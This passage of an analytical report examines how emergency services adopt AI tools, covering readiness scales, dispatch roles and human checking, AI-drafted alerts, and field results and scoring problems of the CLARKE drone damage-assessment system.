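The draft argues from past experience that doing human readiness work late causes trouble, and it gives an engineering reason for the change at TRL 6. It cites no data for where it draws the lines between moderate, high and very high. Such data would have to come from many projects that recorded both ratings at each stage, along with the projects' later outcomes.

Few such projects existed when the matrix was drawn up. Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology*, searched the literature from 2010 to 2022 for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They found 14 case studies, all retrospective, in which researchers asked how a past programme might have gone if its managers had used HRLs. But they found no organisation that had built the scale into a large purchasing process and used it from the start.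 The matrix has 62 cells with a risk rating, and 14 retrospective cases could not have tested it, so its cut-offs are best read as expert judgement.

Supporters sometimes make stronger claims than the matrix supports. Marjorie Censer reported in *Aerospace America* that Sylvain Bruni of the company Aptima said at a 2026 conference panel that "if your human readiness lags technology readiness, you are going to fail". The matrix rates a one-level lag at TRL 5 as only a moderate risk.

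Bruni also called the scale a tool for managing risks, and that use is the best defence of the matrix. A manager who sees "very high" should stop and ask what user testing is missing. Asking takes little effort, and a rough ordering of risks is enough to prompt the question.

Readers can easily mistake the colours for a safety rating. The draft says that keeping the two scales aligned reduces the risk to a system's users as well as to the programme, and the Department of Defense repeated this when it adopted the standard. But engineers commonly define risk as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its consequences, and the matrix includes neither, so a one-level gap gets the same colour whether the software ranks emergency calls or orders office supplies.

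Boring points out that the standard implies a link between low human readiness and human error but doesn't work it out. He sketches the link using SPAR-H, a method from the nuclear industry that multiplies a normal error rate to account for bad conditions. A highly complex task multiplies the rate by 5, and a missing or misleading interface multiplies it by 50. Together they raise the rate from one error in 1,000 attempts to one in 4. This is a worst-case illustration with wide uncertainty, but it shows the kind of calculation that an accident estimate needs.

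Boring also explains why user tests alone can't supply the numbers. Testers need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10 attempts. For an error that occurs once in 1,000, they need about 3,000 attempts, far more than most emergency services could stage. He therefore suggests using error models alongside the tests, including at high readiness levels.

### Buying in a hurry

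Emergency services often buy under pressure, and the Pentagon has a separate route for urgent purchases. When the Pentagon reorganised its purchasing rules in January 2020, the HFES committee matched the human readiness scale to the new routes, including the urgent one. On that route, a review of existing research can replace new studies at levels 1 and 2, the lowest on the scale.

The time saved does little to close the gap between the two ratings if the product is already finished. Suppose a dam is failing and a county has six weeks to put a call-ranking program into service. The software is at TRL 8, and the supplier has no record of work with users. A quick review of existing research could bring the program to HRL 2, which leaves a gap of 6 and very high risk. Even if the county then rushed the program through simulator tests to HRL 6, the gap would be 2, and the risk at TRL 8 would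 still be very high.

The county may reasonably decide to go ahead, because doing without the program also has risks. It could give the program a smaller job, such as suggesting an order for the calls to one supervisor, who still sees every call in order of arrival. Specialists could then focus their tests on that supervisor's tasks and might finish in six weeks.

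## Roles, workflows and user understanding in emergency work

The county with the failing dam could limit the call-ranking program to advising one supervisor. Before anyone tests that arrangement, the county has to decide whether the supervisor may reorder the queue alone, how dispatchers receive the reordered queue, and what the supervisor should know about the calls the program tends to misjudge. Testers need these decisions to judge whether the supervisor did the job well.

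A workflow is the series of steps that turns information into a decision. Roles specify which named person or system does what at each step. User understanding means knowing what the tool does, how it fails and when to ignore it.

### A chatbot's storm graphic

A county emergency manager published an inaccurate AI-generated graphic about Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore on the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. The manager had asked a chatbot to show where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. Grist's account is third-hand, from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who heard about the incident from a meteorologist. Grist did not name the county, describe the error or report any harm.

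According to Myers, the manager was trying to get local officials and organisations to focus on the risk in the county, which was a sensible aim. The chatbot gave him what he asked for, but apparently nobody who knew the forecast looked at the graphic before it was published, and the meteorologist who spotted the problem saw it only afterwards. The manager also seems not to have known that a chatbot can draw a convincing weather map that doesn't match the forecast.

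Most emergency management agencies don't let their staff use generative AI (software that produces text or images on request), Grist reports, though experts believe many staff use it anyway. An agency with such a ban officially has no AI output, so it will not write a procedure for checking the output its staff may be using.

### Who does what

An emergency service has to answer five questions about any AI tool. The answers below are one possible set for the invented dispatch centre.

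| Question | A possible answer for the call-ranking program |
|---|---|
| Who runs it? | A technician on each shift starts it and watches for a stalled feed of calls. |
| Who checks its output? | The shift supervisor reads the transcripts of calls that the program has moved up or down a long way. |
| Who decides? | The dispatcher on each radio channel chooses which crew to send. |
| Who may stop it? | Any dispatcher may hide the ranking on their own screen, and the supervisor may switch it off for everyone. |
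| Who answers for errors? | The centre's director, who approved its use and reviews every serious mistake. |

Specialists use task analysis to break a job into steps and record what information, time and judgement each step takes. They might sit beside dispatchers for several nights, replay recordings of a past flood and ask why a dispatcher sent a crew to the second caller first. The dispatch centre then decides which steps to give the AI tool, a stage called function allocation.

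Task analysis can reveal unplanned work. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, a review of 51 studies, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) describe AIDR, a system that sorts Twitter messages during a disaster. People label a small sample of messages, the program learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats as events change. The system therefore needs labellers throughout the emergency, and Domfeh and Dancy warn that they get tired. If an agency adopted AIDR without assigning labellers beforehand, its own staff would have to label messages during the response.

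911 centres, which take emergency calls in the United States, must decide how to divide work between dispatchers and AI. Several pilot programmes use AI to handle non-emergency calls, judge their urgency and route them. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Christopher Ramos, police chief of Beaumont, California, expects dispatchers to become supervisors of such systems, who step in when a call is complex or dangerous and leave routine calls to the AI.

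When an AI program handles routine calls, either the program or a dispatcher has to decide when a call is no longer routine. If the program decides, the dispatcher never hears the calls it wrongly classifies as routine, such as one from a quiet caller who cannot speak freely because an attacker is in the room. Leaving the decision to the dispatcher means they have to listen in on routine calls, which uses up much of the time saved. As a compromise, the program could pass on every call that contains certain words or long silences, and a dispatcher could review a sample of the rest.

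The police and community members on panels Ramos convened in May 2025 worried about system failures, misread information and public trust, though many concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks if agencies were careful. Their views are informed opinion about the future and include no results from a working centre. Ramos warns that a rushed rollout could cause delayed responses, preventable harm and lawsuits. In Syracuse, New York, a public employees' union has already sued the local government for using an AI service to answer non-emergency 911 calls, according to Grist.

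Small agencies may struggle to fill the five roles. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) found that more than half of local emergency management agencies had one permanent full-time employee or none. Among local respondents, 56% of chief emergency officials had other official duties, compared with 63% in places with fewer than 50,000 people. Some were also firefighters. If the chart names the emergency manager as the checker and that person is out with a fire crew when the output arrives, nobody is there to check it, so the chart also needs to name a deputy, perhaps in another agency.

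Roles also have to outlast the people who first fill them. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on views gathered from 49 participants in 37 organisations for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. One official's jurisdiction had been ready for a particular incident because someone had built the right capability years before. But staff no longer trained on it as they once had, and the people who knew it well were from two or three rounds of preparation earlier.

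### What a human check is worth

Agencies often say that a human will check the AI's output. Experiments suggest that this gives little assurance until the agency specifies who will check, what that person will know and how much time they will have.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses appeared in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains. Working together improved performance when people were better at the task than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

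Letting a person overrule the program will not necessarily improve the result. Dispatchers help most when they know something the program doesn't, such as that a street floods early or that a certain caller rings every night. When they know less than the program, overruling it may do harm. The centre should therefore assign its checker to the kinds of call where dispatchers are likely to know more. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the program probably now outperforms people at more tasks.

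Time also affects whether people catch AI errors. Domfeh and Dancy report an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the habit of staying close to the first answer one sees. Participants had a limited time to accept or reject an AI prediction. When the prediction was wrong, they disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds and 67% if they had 25 seconds.

Suppose a program in a dispatch centre ranks 200 calls in a night and gets 10 of them badly wrong. At those rates, a supervisor who spent 10 seconds checking each call would miss about five of the errors, and one who spent 25 seconds would miss about three. Catching the two additional errors would take 50 more minutes of the supervisor's night.

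Rastogi and colleagues tested a faster arrangement that gives people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Combined with explanations, it reduced anchoring further and made the joint decisions more accurate. If the program had low confidence in 40 of the 200 calls, the extra checking would take 10 minutes. But the supervisor would have less time to catch errors the program made with high confidence.

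These percentages should not be used directly in a staffing plan. The experiment measured disagreement with wrong predictions, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The participants were not dispatchers handling real calls. Dispatchers know their district and the usual pattern of calls, which should help them spot mistakes. But they also work for hours with phones ringing and lives at stake, and may not discover a wrong answer until much later. The laboratory results don't show whether dispatchers would do better or worse than the participants. The mechanism probably carries over, because hurried people in a control room have the same reason to rely on an answer that is already on the screen.

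Domfeh and Dancy provide little evidence to settle this question, because many of the performance figures they collect, such as 99% accuracy in detecting wildfires, describe the software alone. They call for rigorous evaluation in real conditions. An emergency service can do a small version itself by replaying old calls with some deliberately wrong rankings and counting how many its staff catch.

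### Where the output goes

An accurate tool may be useless if its output arrives in the wrong place or form. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US Air Force, describes a study by Beede and colleagues of an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system matched human specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons the researchers discovered only by watching the clinics at work. They recommended field research before and alongside technical testing.

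The National Academies committee contrasts this with successful clinical systems that Singer and colleagues studied, whose developers and users had repeatedly exchanged ideas about the design. Singer's team looked at successes, so we cannot tell from their study how many projects consulted users just as closely and still failed. The Thai case is stronger evidence, since the system had already been shown to be accurate and failed because of the setting.

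The first decision for the call-ranking program is which screen the ranking appears on. If it appears on a separate website, someone has to copy it into the dispatch system, and they will stop doing so on a busy night. Officials told Greenberg and Anderson that their existing systems often can't exchange data, so staff combine information by hand. A small-town official described watching several platforms at once.

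New AI tools can make this worse. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 US professionals and sorted 136 possible uses of AI into seven categories. They found that commercial products are very expensive and usually serve narrow purposes. In *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a RAND podcast about its survey of the market, Jessica Jensen calls the result a "stacking problem", in which an agency would have to buy, connect and learn many tools that each cover a small part of what it needs.

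The centre and the supplier also need to agree on the format of the program's output. If the program scores each call from 0 to 1 but the dispatch system uses five priority codes, somebody has to choose the cut-offs. If the cut-off for a lights-and-siren response is 0.80, a call at 0.79 waits, and moving the cut-off changes how many ambulances are free for the next call. The people who run the service should make that choice, but if they don't, the supplier's programmer probably will. The centre should also require every ranking to show the time of its last update, because a frozen list looks the same as a current one.

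#### When the network or the tool fails

Jensen says that nearly all the products RAND examined need a steady internet connection. That may not matter for a planning tool in a quiet month, but it matters a great deal during an emergency response. Most products also need someone with IT skills to set them up or maintain them, and a significant share depend on another product, so an agency could lose its AI tool if another supplier's system fails.

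Police1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* describes a 2025 survey in which 911 centres reported rising system outages and burnout. A 911 association ran the survey with Carbyne, which sells call-handling technology and benefits if centres decide they need new systems. But more outages are also a reason for centres to plan for working without the technology.

The National Academies committee recommends mapping which later steps would suffer if an AI system degraded or failed. In the dispatch centre, the map might show that the ambulance service and two hospitals had started using the ranking to plan their own work. The centre would then need to warn them when it switched the program off.

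A fallback procedure can be short. The dispatch system keeps the calls in order of arrival whether or not the program is running. If the ranking is more than five minutes old, the screen hides it and the supervisor announces over the radio that dispatchers are back to order of arrival. When the program returns, the ranking stays hidden until someone has entered the calls that staff wrote down on paper, since the program would otherwise rank an incomplete queue. The centre has to drill this procedure because dispatchers who have relied on the ranking for a year may be slow at sorting calls themselves. Ideally, someone shuts off the program without notice during an exercise.

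#### When outside teams join

Large disasters bring in teams from other counties and states, who may use different software or none. Betzsold, Otte and colleagues held exercises for the US Department of Homeland Security in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in spring 2025, and reported on them in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (2025). Participants, who included emergency managers, police, firefighters and utility staff, said working across jurisdictions was one of their main difficulties. Each authority holds its own data, so people in one place struggle to see how their decisions affect neighbouring places. An earlier report from the same programme, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research Final Summary Report* (Lesperance, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2024), recommended open standards for sharing information.

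Shared standards will take years. In the meantime, a county can decide what to give a visiting crew that has no access to the program. This might be the street address, the problem, the time of the call and a contact, read over the radio or printed on paper. The county can also decide that visitors never see the raw score, since they haven't learned what it means.

The method used in the three cities would suit a county that wants to work out a new workflow before buying anything. Small groups first listed what a solution had to achieve and what problems it had to avoid, such as inaccuracy or mental overload. They then identified a problem in their own work and designed an imaginary tool using cards that described what it could do, what it looked like and how people controlled it. They also discussed how the tool would change their work and how people might misuse it. Betzsold and colleagues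 chose this approach because technology developed without its users is often shelved quickly. The exercises dealt with reducing long-term risks rather than responding to disasters, and the tools didn't exist, so the results show what users want but not whether it would work under pressure.

### What users need to know

Users first need to know what the tool was built for. A program trained to rank ordinary emergency calls may have had no training data from a flood in which half the callers are stranded on roofs. The National Academies committee notes that machine-learning systems can work well in narrow applications yet struggle with data only slightly different from their training data. People then unexpectedly have to take over the system's work. The committee would address this by making the system's limits clear to users. It points out that research on explaining AI has focused far more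 on developers than on users.

Users also need to know the tool's usual errors, described in terms of their own work. For example, a dispatcher can listen for problem calls after learning that the tool ranks calm callers too low, misses words on bad lines and confuses two streets with similar names. An accuracy figure of 91% doesn't show which calls those are.

For *Resilient Systems* (2026), researchers at George Mason University interviewed 17 people from emergency services and local government in Arlington and Fairfax, in northern Virginia. One dispatcher described having to guess what callers meant when the telephone interpreting service didn't recognise a dialect or took too long to connect. Many interviewees hoped that AI translation, then in pilot use, would do better. It may well do so, but dispatchers know when they are guessing, whereas a fluent mistranslation gives them no warning.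 Users would therefore have to learn in advance which languages the tool handles badly.

#### What a confidence score means

Many AI tools attach a confidence score to each answer. If a program's scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the calls it marks "urgent, 0.90" are urgent. The score doesn't measure how urgent a call is or the caller's chance of dying. A burst water main that threatens a hospital might score 0.60 because the wording was unusual, while a routine chest pain call might score 0.95 because the program was trained on thousands of similar calls.

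Calibration also depends on conditions. Developers may have checked the program's scores against a year of ordinary calls, but in a flood, answers with the same score could be right far less often. People can't see this unless someone compares the scores with what crews find on arrival. Rastogi's method of spending more time on low-confidence answers depends on the same check, because it uses the scores to decide where people focus their attention.

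#### When to ignore the tool

People in the Virginia interviews were uneasy about AI advice that conflicts with judgement built over years on the job. One said that the technology was outpacing their comfort, and another that "you still have to do and check the work". In workshops for a Virginia Tech case study, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), most practitioners were also cautious, citing bias and systems whose reasoning nobody could see.

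Dispatchers need a written rule, not just caution, to know when to ignore the tool's ranking. The centre might tell staff to ignore it whenever the transcript is visibly garbled, the caller is speaking a language outside the tested list, or the call comes from an area where the network has just failed. In any other case where a dispatcher disagreed with the ranking, the dispatcher's decision would stand, and they would press a button to record it.

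The record matters because the pooled experiments suggest that people sometimes overrule a program that was right. After a few months, the centre could see which kinds of override had helped and adjust the rule. The National Academies committee recommends a similar repository, where users and supervisors record erroneous or unexpected behaviour and someone routinely analyses the entries.

#### Training before the emergency

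In Virginia, emergency managers planned to train a small group first, who would then train everyone else. This method is cheap and gives each station someone to ask. It also passes on the first group's misunderstandings, so the centre should test the last people trained as well as the first. The interviews show what responders think and plan, not how well the training works. The researchers conclude that AI has significantly enhanced disaster management, but the impressions of 17 volunteers can't establish that, especially since the researchers chose the district for its early use of AI.

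Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants work for organisations that have not yet approved a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and they worried about how their teams might be using one anyway. They feared that without guidance and training, less experienced colleagues in particular would miss errors and base recommendations on them. In one jurisdiction, an experienced planner already checks the output whenever staff use a model to compare plans with set criteria. Lesperance and colleagues, whose programme consulted more than 230 people, recommended training modules and certificates in AI for emergency managers.

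Training that shows only the tool working prepares people poorly for its failures. Trainees should work under time pressure with a mix of right and wrong rankings, then learn which wrong ones they accepted. This recommendation follows from the anchoring experiment, but it would take a trial with working dispatchers to show how much such practice helps and how long the benefit lasts. In the meantime, a short refresher before storm season would be a reasonable precaution.

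### The case for going ahead now

There is a serious argument that emergency services don't have time for all this preparation. People without AI also make deadly mistakes. Grist describes the mudslide that killed 23 people in Montecito, California, after the 2017 Thomas Fire. Officials had told residents of a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be prepared to leave, when most of them should have left at once. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, argues that AI would probably write a better alert than someone who last sent one 15 years ago and has the phone ringing and the radio blaring.

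Staffing strengthens the argument, because a requirement to fill five roles before using an AI tool could amount to a ban for a one-person office. Local respondents told Argonne that administrative work took 21% of their staff time on average, and many said they would use extra money or staff to get rid of it. The real situation may be worse than the survey suggests. Nearly 24% of local agencies responded, according to the International Association of Emergency Managers' *EM Capacity Study* (2025), and the most overstretched offices may have been the least likely to. AI can already ease some of this load. One state official told Greenberg and Anderson that an internal language model had cut the time needed to prepare a federal disaster request from several days to hours.

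Staff are using AI whether or not their agencies are ready. Argonne collected its responses between August 2024 and March 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *As Trump Shrinks FEMA*. Jensen says the study found very few agencies with access to AI tools, but she says anecdotal evidence a year later suggests many are experimenting. Some of Greenberg and Anderson's participants, or their staff, use personal accounts. Those who do so unofficially say they enter only public information because they don't fully understand how the companies store what they enter.

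The case for using the tool is strong enough to rule out waiting for a perfect plan, but its weakness is the assumption that a hurried, inexperienced person will benefit as much as an expert would. Grist describes a flood alert that a New Mexico county sent to residents, which misspelled "breached" and didn't say who had sent it or who should leave. A model from the company EM1 rewrote it within seconds. The new version named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher whose work EM1 used to train the model, thought it was far better.

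The rewritten alert also had three blanks, for the location of the flood, the area to evacuate and the official source of updates. The model could not have supplied these, so the county official would have had to fill them in correctly. The original said that the park was open to RVs as well as people and pets, but the new version left out RVs, which might have mattered to someone with a camper van. The example supports using AI to draft alerts, and it shows what the human has to supply and check.

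EM1's executives say that their model already beats almost any human emergency manager, but they are judging their own product. The company has contracts with around a hundred agencies and school districts, none of which yet uses the model to automate extreme weather alerts. Dale would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control when it went out, a workflow with separate roles for drafting the alert and approving its release.

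A small office can settle the essentials in one page that lists the permitted uses, the facts a person must fill in and the person who approves each message. If the office has only one employee, it could agree with the next county that their duty officers will check each other's messages. Greenberg and Anderson recommend running pilots before full use, adopting an interim policy if the final one isn't ready, and choosing tools that staff use in their daily work, so that they have practice before an emergency. An office can also try a tool during exercises, when little is at stake.

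That page is more urgent because informal use is widespread. People who already use chatbots through personal accounts take on the tool's risks without a checker or a fallback, and permission with conditions would bring that use into the open. Skipping a step would still be justified in some situations. If the water is rising and the only choice is between no alert and an AI draft that one tired official has read, the official should send the draft. The Alabama storm graphic was different because a hurricane gives days of warning, and the county could have arranged long before for a forecaster to look at any weather map before it went out.

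## A drone damage-assessment tool rated on both scales

CLARKE (Computer Vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices) is an AI system that labels damage to buildings and roads in drone photographs. A person checks its labels before emergency managers see them. Roboticist Robin Murphy's team at Texas A&M University built it. Florida's emergency services used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024 and again in a large exercise in May 2026.

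Drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, explain that specialists in a disaster area cannot transmit or study that much data, which delays decisions. CLARKE makes an initial damage assessment from the images for them.

Nearly all the published evidence comes from the developers, who also ran the system each time. They have been frank about what went wrong, and these reports deserve more trust than their reports of success.

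*CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) describes the 52 image maps of ten American disasters that the developers used to train and test CLARKE's models. An image map, or orthomosaic, is a set of overlapping photographs stitched together by software so that every pixel has a latitude and longitude. A pool of 130 annotators gave each of 21,716 buildings one of five labels: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed or "un-classified". Reviewers then corrected the labels. About two-thirds of the buildings come from a single storm, Hurricane Ian. The developers trained the building models on the 40 maps from six of the disasters, including Ian, and tested them on the 12 maps from the other four.

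### Eight steps and three groups of people

Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, set out the workflow that drone teams now learn:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The team flies a survey with the camera pointing straight down, then stitches the photographs into an image map on a laptop. | Drone team |
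| 4 | The team uploads the image map, or carries it on a drive to the nearest base. | Drone team |
| 5 | The model labels the buildings and roads that appear on existing public maps. | Data manager |
| 6 | The software packages the labels as map files, pictures and a spreadsheet of addresses. | Data manager |
| 7 | The data manager checks the labels for errors. | Data manager |
| 8 | The data manager puts the results in a shared store for emergency managers. | Data manager |

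The drone team, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact. The data manager works only with the files and knows nothing about the flight. The emergency managers expect the labels to be correct, and anyone in the incident command may open them. The workflow's eight steps end at delivery, so they don't include assigning someone to use the map of damaged houses to order a crew out. An agency that adopts the workflow has to add that step itself.

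CLARKE assesses only buildings and roads that are already on the map, which reduces computation but carries the map's mistakes into the results. In the 2026 exercise, the public map showed a large apartment complex as one building, so the model gave the whole complex one label.

### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Florida's drone task force, FL-UAS1, flew its 2024 missions for its own purposes, and the researchers ran the model when suitable pictures were available. They worked remotely and checked every result by hand before sending it on. By their count, the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

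*Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong. Its most instructive case is Dekle Beach, a small settlement on the Gulf coast that Hurricane Helene hit in September 2024. The field connection was so weak that the crew had to shrink the image to about 15 megabytes before sending it, which left each pixel covering 25.3 centimetres of ground. The coarsest of the 52 images in the developers' collection has 12.7-centimetre pixels, and most are far finer. The researchers judged the tool's labels for the Dekle Beach image invalid and withheld them.

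After the field crews had gone home, the researchers got the full-size image and ran the model again. The two runs gave different results for 82.6% of the buildings.

The researchers also used Dekle Beach to measure the effect of misaligned building outlines. Outlines on public maps often sit slightly to one side of the buildings in a drone image because both sources have positioning errors, and the offset varies within an image. A person can drag the outlines into position, and at Dekle Beach 13 adjustments corrected 46 outlines. When the researchers compared labels from the misaligned outlines with labels from the corrected ones, 39.1% disagreed.

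Both percentages fit a total of 46 buildings exactly (38 and 18 of them), so they appear to come from that one settlement and may not hold elsewhere. They also measure disagreement rather than error. If two runs label a house differently, at least one label is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Manzini and colleagues later wrote in their deployment paper that misalignment had degraded the model's performance by at least 39.1%, which the comparison can't establish. It does show that the output depends heavily on conditions that an emergency manager reading a coloured map cannot see.

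The human check at Dekle Beach kept bad labels from going out, but emergency managers got no damage labels for the settlement while the crews were there. The total of 415 buildings still seems to include the settlement's buildings, because the data volume the developers report for Helene equals that of the shrunken image plus the other Helene image.

#### A day's wait for 18 minutes of computing

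Slow transmission delayed results more than anything else. On every mission, the researchers waited about a day between hearing that pictures existed and being able to process them. Crews relied on satellite and emergency mobile links, and their other work took priority over uploads. One Helene image map was delivered to the emergency managers by hand, so the researchers could not run the model on it until the crews had left.

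CLARKE's computing takes minutes, but in 2024 the whole process, from drone flight to delivered assessment, took about as long as manual assessment. Manzini's statement that CLARKE delivers assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours", in Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), is true of the computing.

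#### One overloaded map specialist

For Debby, the researchers sent their results mainly as files for professional mapping software, assuming that emergency managers would find these easy to use and would prefer them. The operations centre had only one specialist who could work with such files, and that person was soon overwhelmed. For Helene, the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which anyone could open.

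The new formats solved a problem unrelated to the model's accuracy. An afternoon of testing sample files with a few emergency managers, which is the kind of test that belongs at HRL 4, would probably have revealed it before the storm.

#### What responders did with the road labels

A separate model labels roads as clear, partly damaged or totally damaged. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report that it processed about three square miles in five minutes during the hurricane responses. They then talked to the people who had used it and learned that responders went to look at any road with a damage label, to find out whether the damage would stop their vehicles. Responders largely ignored the many "clear" labels. They tolerated more errors when the labels came early, and they distrusted the output when the road lines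 didn't match the roads in the images.

The developers concluded that the road model had operational value in the first hours, when information is scarce, but their own test scores gave reason for doubt. They measured overlap, which is the length of road correctly given a label divided by the length that was given that label or should have been. A perfect score is 1. On disasters that the model had not seen in training, it scored 0.839 for clear roads, 0.160 for totally damaged roads and 0.002 for partly damaged roads, which it almost never found. The model missed a great deal of damage, which was a problem for the responders who said that missed damage bothered them more than false alarms.

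### Training came mostly after first use

During the 2024 storms, Florida agencies got only informal training, and the people at Debby learned on the job. Formal training followed, and by autumn 2025 the team had taught 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The course covered the strengths and limits of aerial pictures, the kinds of error to expect and their usual direction, how long processing takes, the output formats, how to fly so that the pictures suit the model, and whom to call for help. Users of any AI tool need to know much the same things before an emergency.

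At the end, 21 of the 91 filled in a survey. Nine expected to use CLARKE in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no. Those who responded may have been keener than the rest. The survey measured intentions, and the deployment paper doesn't report how well anyone could read the maps by the end.

Participants asked only one question about how the developers had evaluated the model. They wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing workflows. This sensible priority worried the developers less than one might expect. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, Florida practitioners in tabletop exercises were open to 50% accuracy if the information came within a day. People say they would accept errors more easily in an exercise than after sending a crew to the wrong street, so the finding shows that speed matters to them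 but doesn't set a safe threshold.

A later two-hour online course, held in September 2025, ended in a written test. Texas A&M designed it to teach emergency managers with no knowledge of AI to read the software's output and to ask for maps of routes around damaged roads. Texas A&M and the Florida task force would still install and run the software, so the course did not add any data managers. By November 2026, the number of trained responders had risen to 125. They came from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico.

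### The exercise of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise (CURSE'26). It trained 23 drone teams from Florida and Missouri, which flew from their home areas and sent their pictures to a central unit in Tallahassee. The developers tested CLARKE on nine image maps produced by seven of the teams. Seven of the maps came from Florida and two from Missouri. One of the developers acted as data manager. Processing took an average of 3.5 minutes per map.

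#### Is 0.834 a good score?

The maps showed 320 buildings, and the model achieved a micro F1 of 0.834. For a single label,

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of buildings that correctly received the label, FP the number that received it wrongly, and FN the number that should have received it but did not. Micro F1 adds up these counts across all the labels before dividing. When every building has one true label and one predicted label, each mistake counts once as an FP and once as an FN, and the formula reduces to the share of buildings with the right label. The model therefore got about 267 buildings right and 53 wrong.

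A manual check found damage on only 31 of the 320 buildings. A rule that labels every building "no damage" would get 289 right and score 0.903, which is higher than the model's score.

The comparison is uncertain because some of the 289 buildings may have had "un-classified" as their true label, and the rule would get each of those wrong. If there were 10, its score would fall to 0.872, and 22 would bring it down to the model's 0.834. In the mistakes that Manzini and colleagues illustrate in the exercise paper, the model marked a long factory and buildings in shadow "un-classified" when the true label was "no damage". Errors like these lower the model's score but not the rule's. The rule probably scores higher than the model, though enough truly "un-classified" buildings would reverse the result.

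The model is still useful, because a rule that labels every building "no damage" can never find a damaged house. But micro F1 is the wrong measure for a place with so little damage. Macro F1 averages the separate F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The "no damage" rule has an F1 of 0.95 on that label and zero on the other four, for an average of 0.19. The model deployed in 2024 had a macro F1 of 0.554 on 4,092 buildings from disasters it had not seen, compared with 0.175 for random labels. This is much better evidence that CLARKE can tell damaged buildings from sound ones, though a score of 0.554 still means many mistakes.

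However, the exercise used a different building model, which combines an image-reading network (a vision transformer) with a component called UperNet. The best version of that combination scored 0.372 when the developers compared eight designs in 2025. They have since refined it, but the exercise paper gives no macro F1 for the new version because the exercise included too few kinds of damage for a meaningful score.

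The kind of error also matters. If the model leaves a building "un-classified", someone only has to look at the picture, but if it marks a collapsed house as undamaged, a crew may go elsewhere.

#### Sound roads marked as damaged

The road model labelled 35.3% of the 50.5 kilometres of road as damaged, or nearly 18 kilometres. The developers expected it to label about 5%, or 2.5 kilometres, mostly roads under trees or under construction. Even if it found all of those, at least six of every seven kilometres it flagged were false alarms.

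In the worst case, the model marked nearly 80% of the roads on one map as totally damaged, but that map contained only 250 metres of road. The larger problem was a dense urban map, where the model flagged half of the 22.85 kilometres of road. That was almost two-thirds of all the road it flagged. No map came close to the expected 95% undamaged, and the best, from Missouri, had 89.5%.

The developers trace the errors to three causes. Road lines on the public map often ran beside the road in the picture, especially where a planted strip divided the lanes, so the model was judging grass. The model also mistook shadows and dark tar for damage, and trees hid the road surface. Pilots can reduce the shadows by flying at midday or under cloud, and better software could shift the lines, but neither would reveal the road under the trees.

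In the exercise paper, the developers call the road part of the tool "not ready for operational deployment". A year earlier, they had taken responders' approval of a road model of the same type as strong evidence that it would work in new places. That evidence was conversations and a few sample pictures from missions over rural areas with real damage. Responders who check every flag can tolerate a few false alarms. With 18 kilometres of false alarms, they would probably stop checking and begin to abandon the tool.

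#### What an exercise can and cannot test

The exercise tested the workflow well, because crews from agencies outside the research team flew, stitched and uploaded their own pictures, and the results reached the people who would receive them in a disaster. Uploads took around an hour with the networks intact, so they would probably take longer after a real storm. The developers conclude that the model should run on site with the drone team, a practice known as edge computing. Manzini and Gottron say in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE can already run on a standard laptop without a connection, but in the exercise it ran on a powerful desktop computer after the upload.

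The exercise could not show whether the model recognises a destroyed house, because there was no disaster damage. To avoid worrying residents, crews flew mostly over industrial parks, public facilities and empty countryside, whereas after a hurricane they fly mostly over homes. The coarsest image had 12.7-centimetre pixels, half the size of those in the shrunken Dekle Beach picture, so the exercise did not repeat the conditions that had spoiled the labels there.

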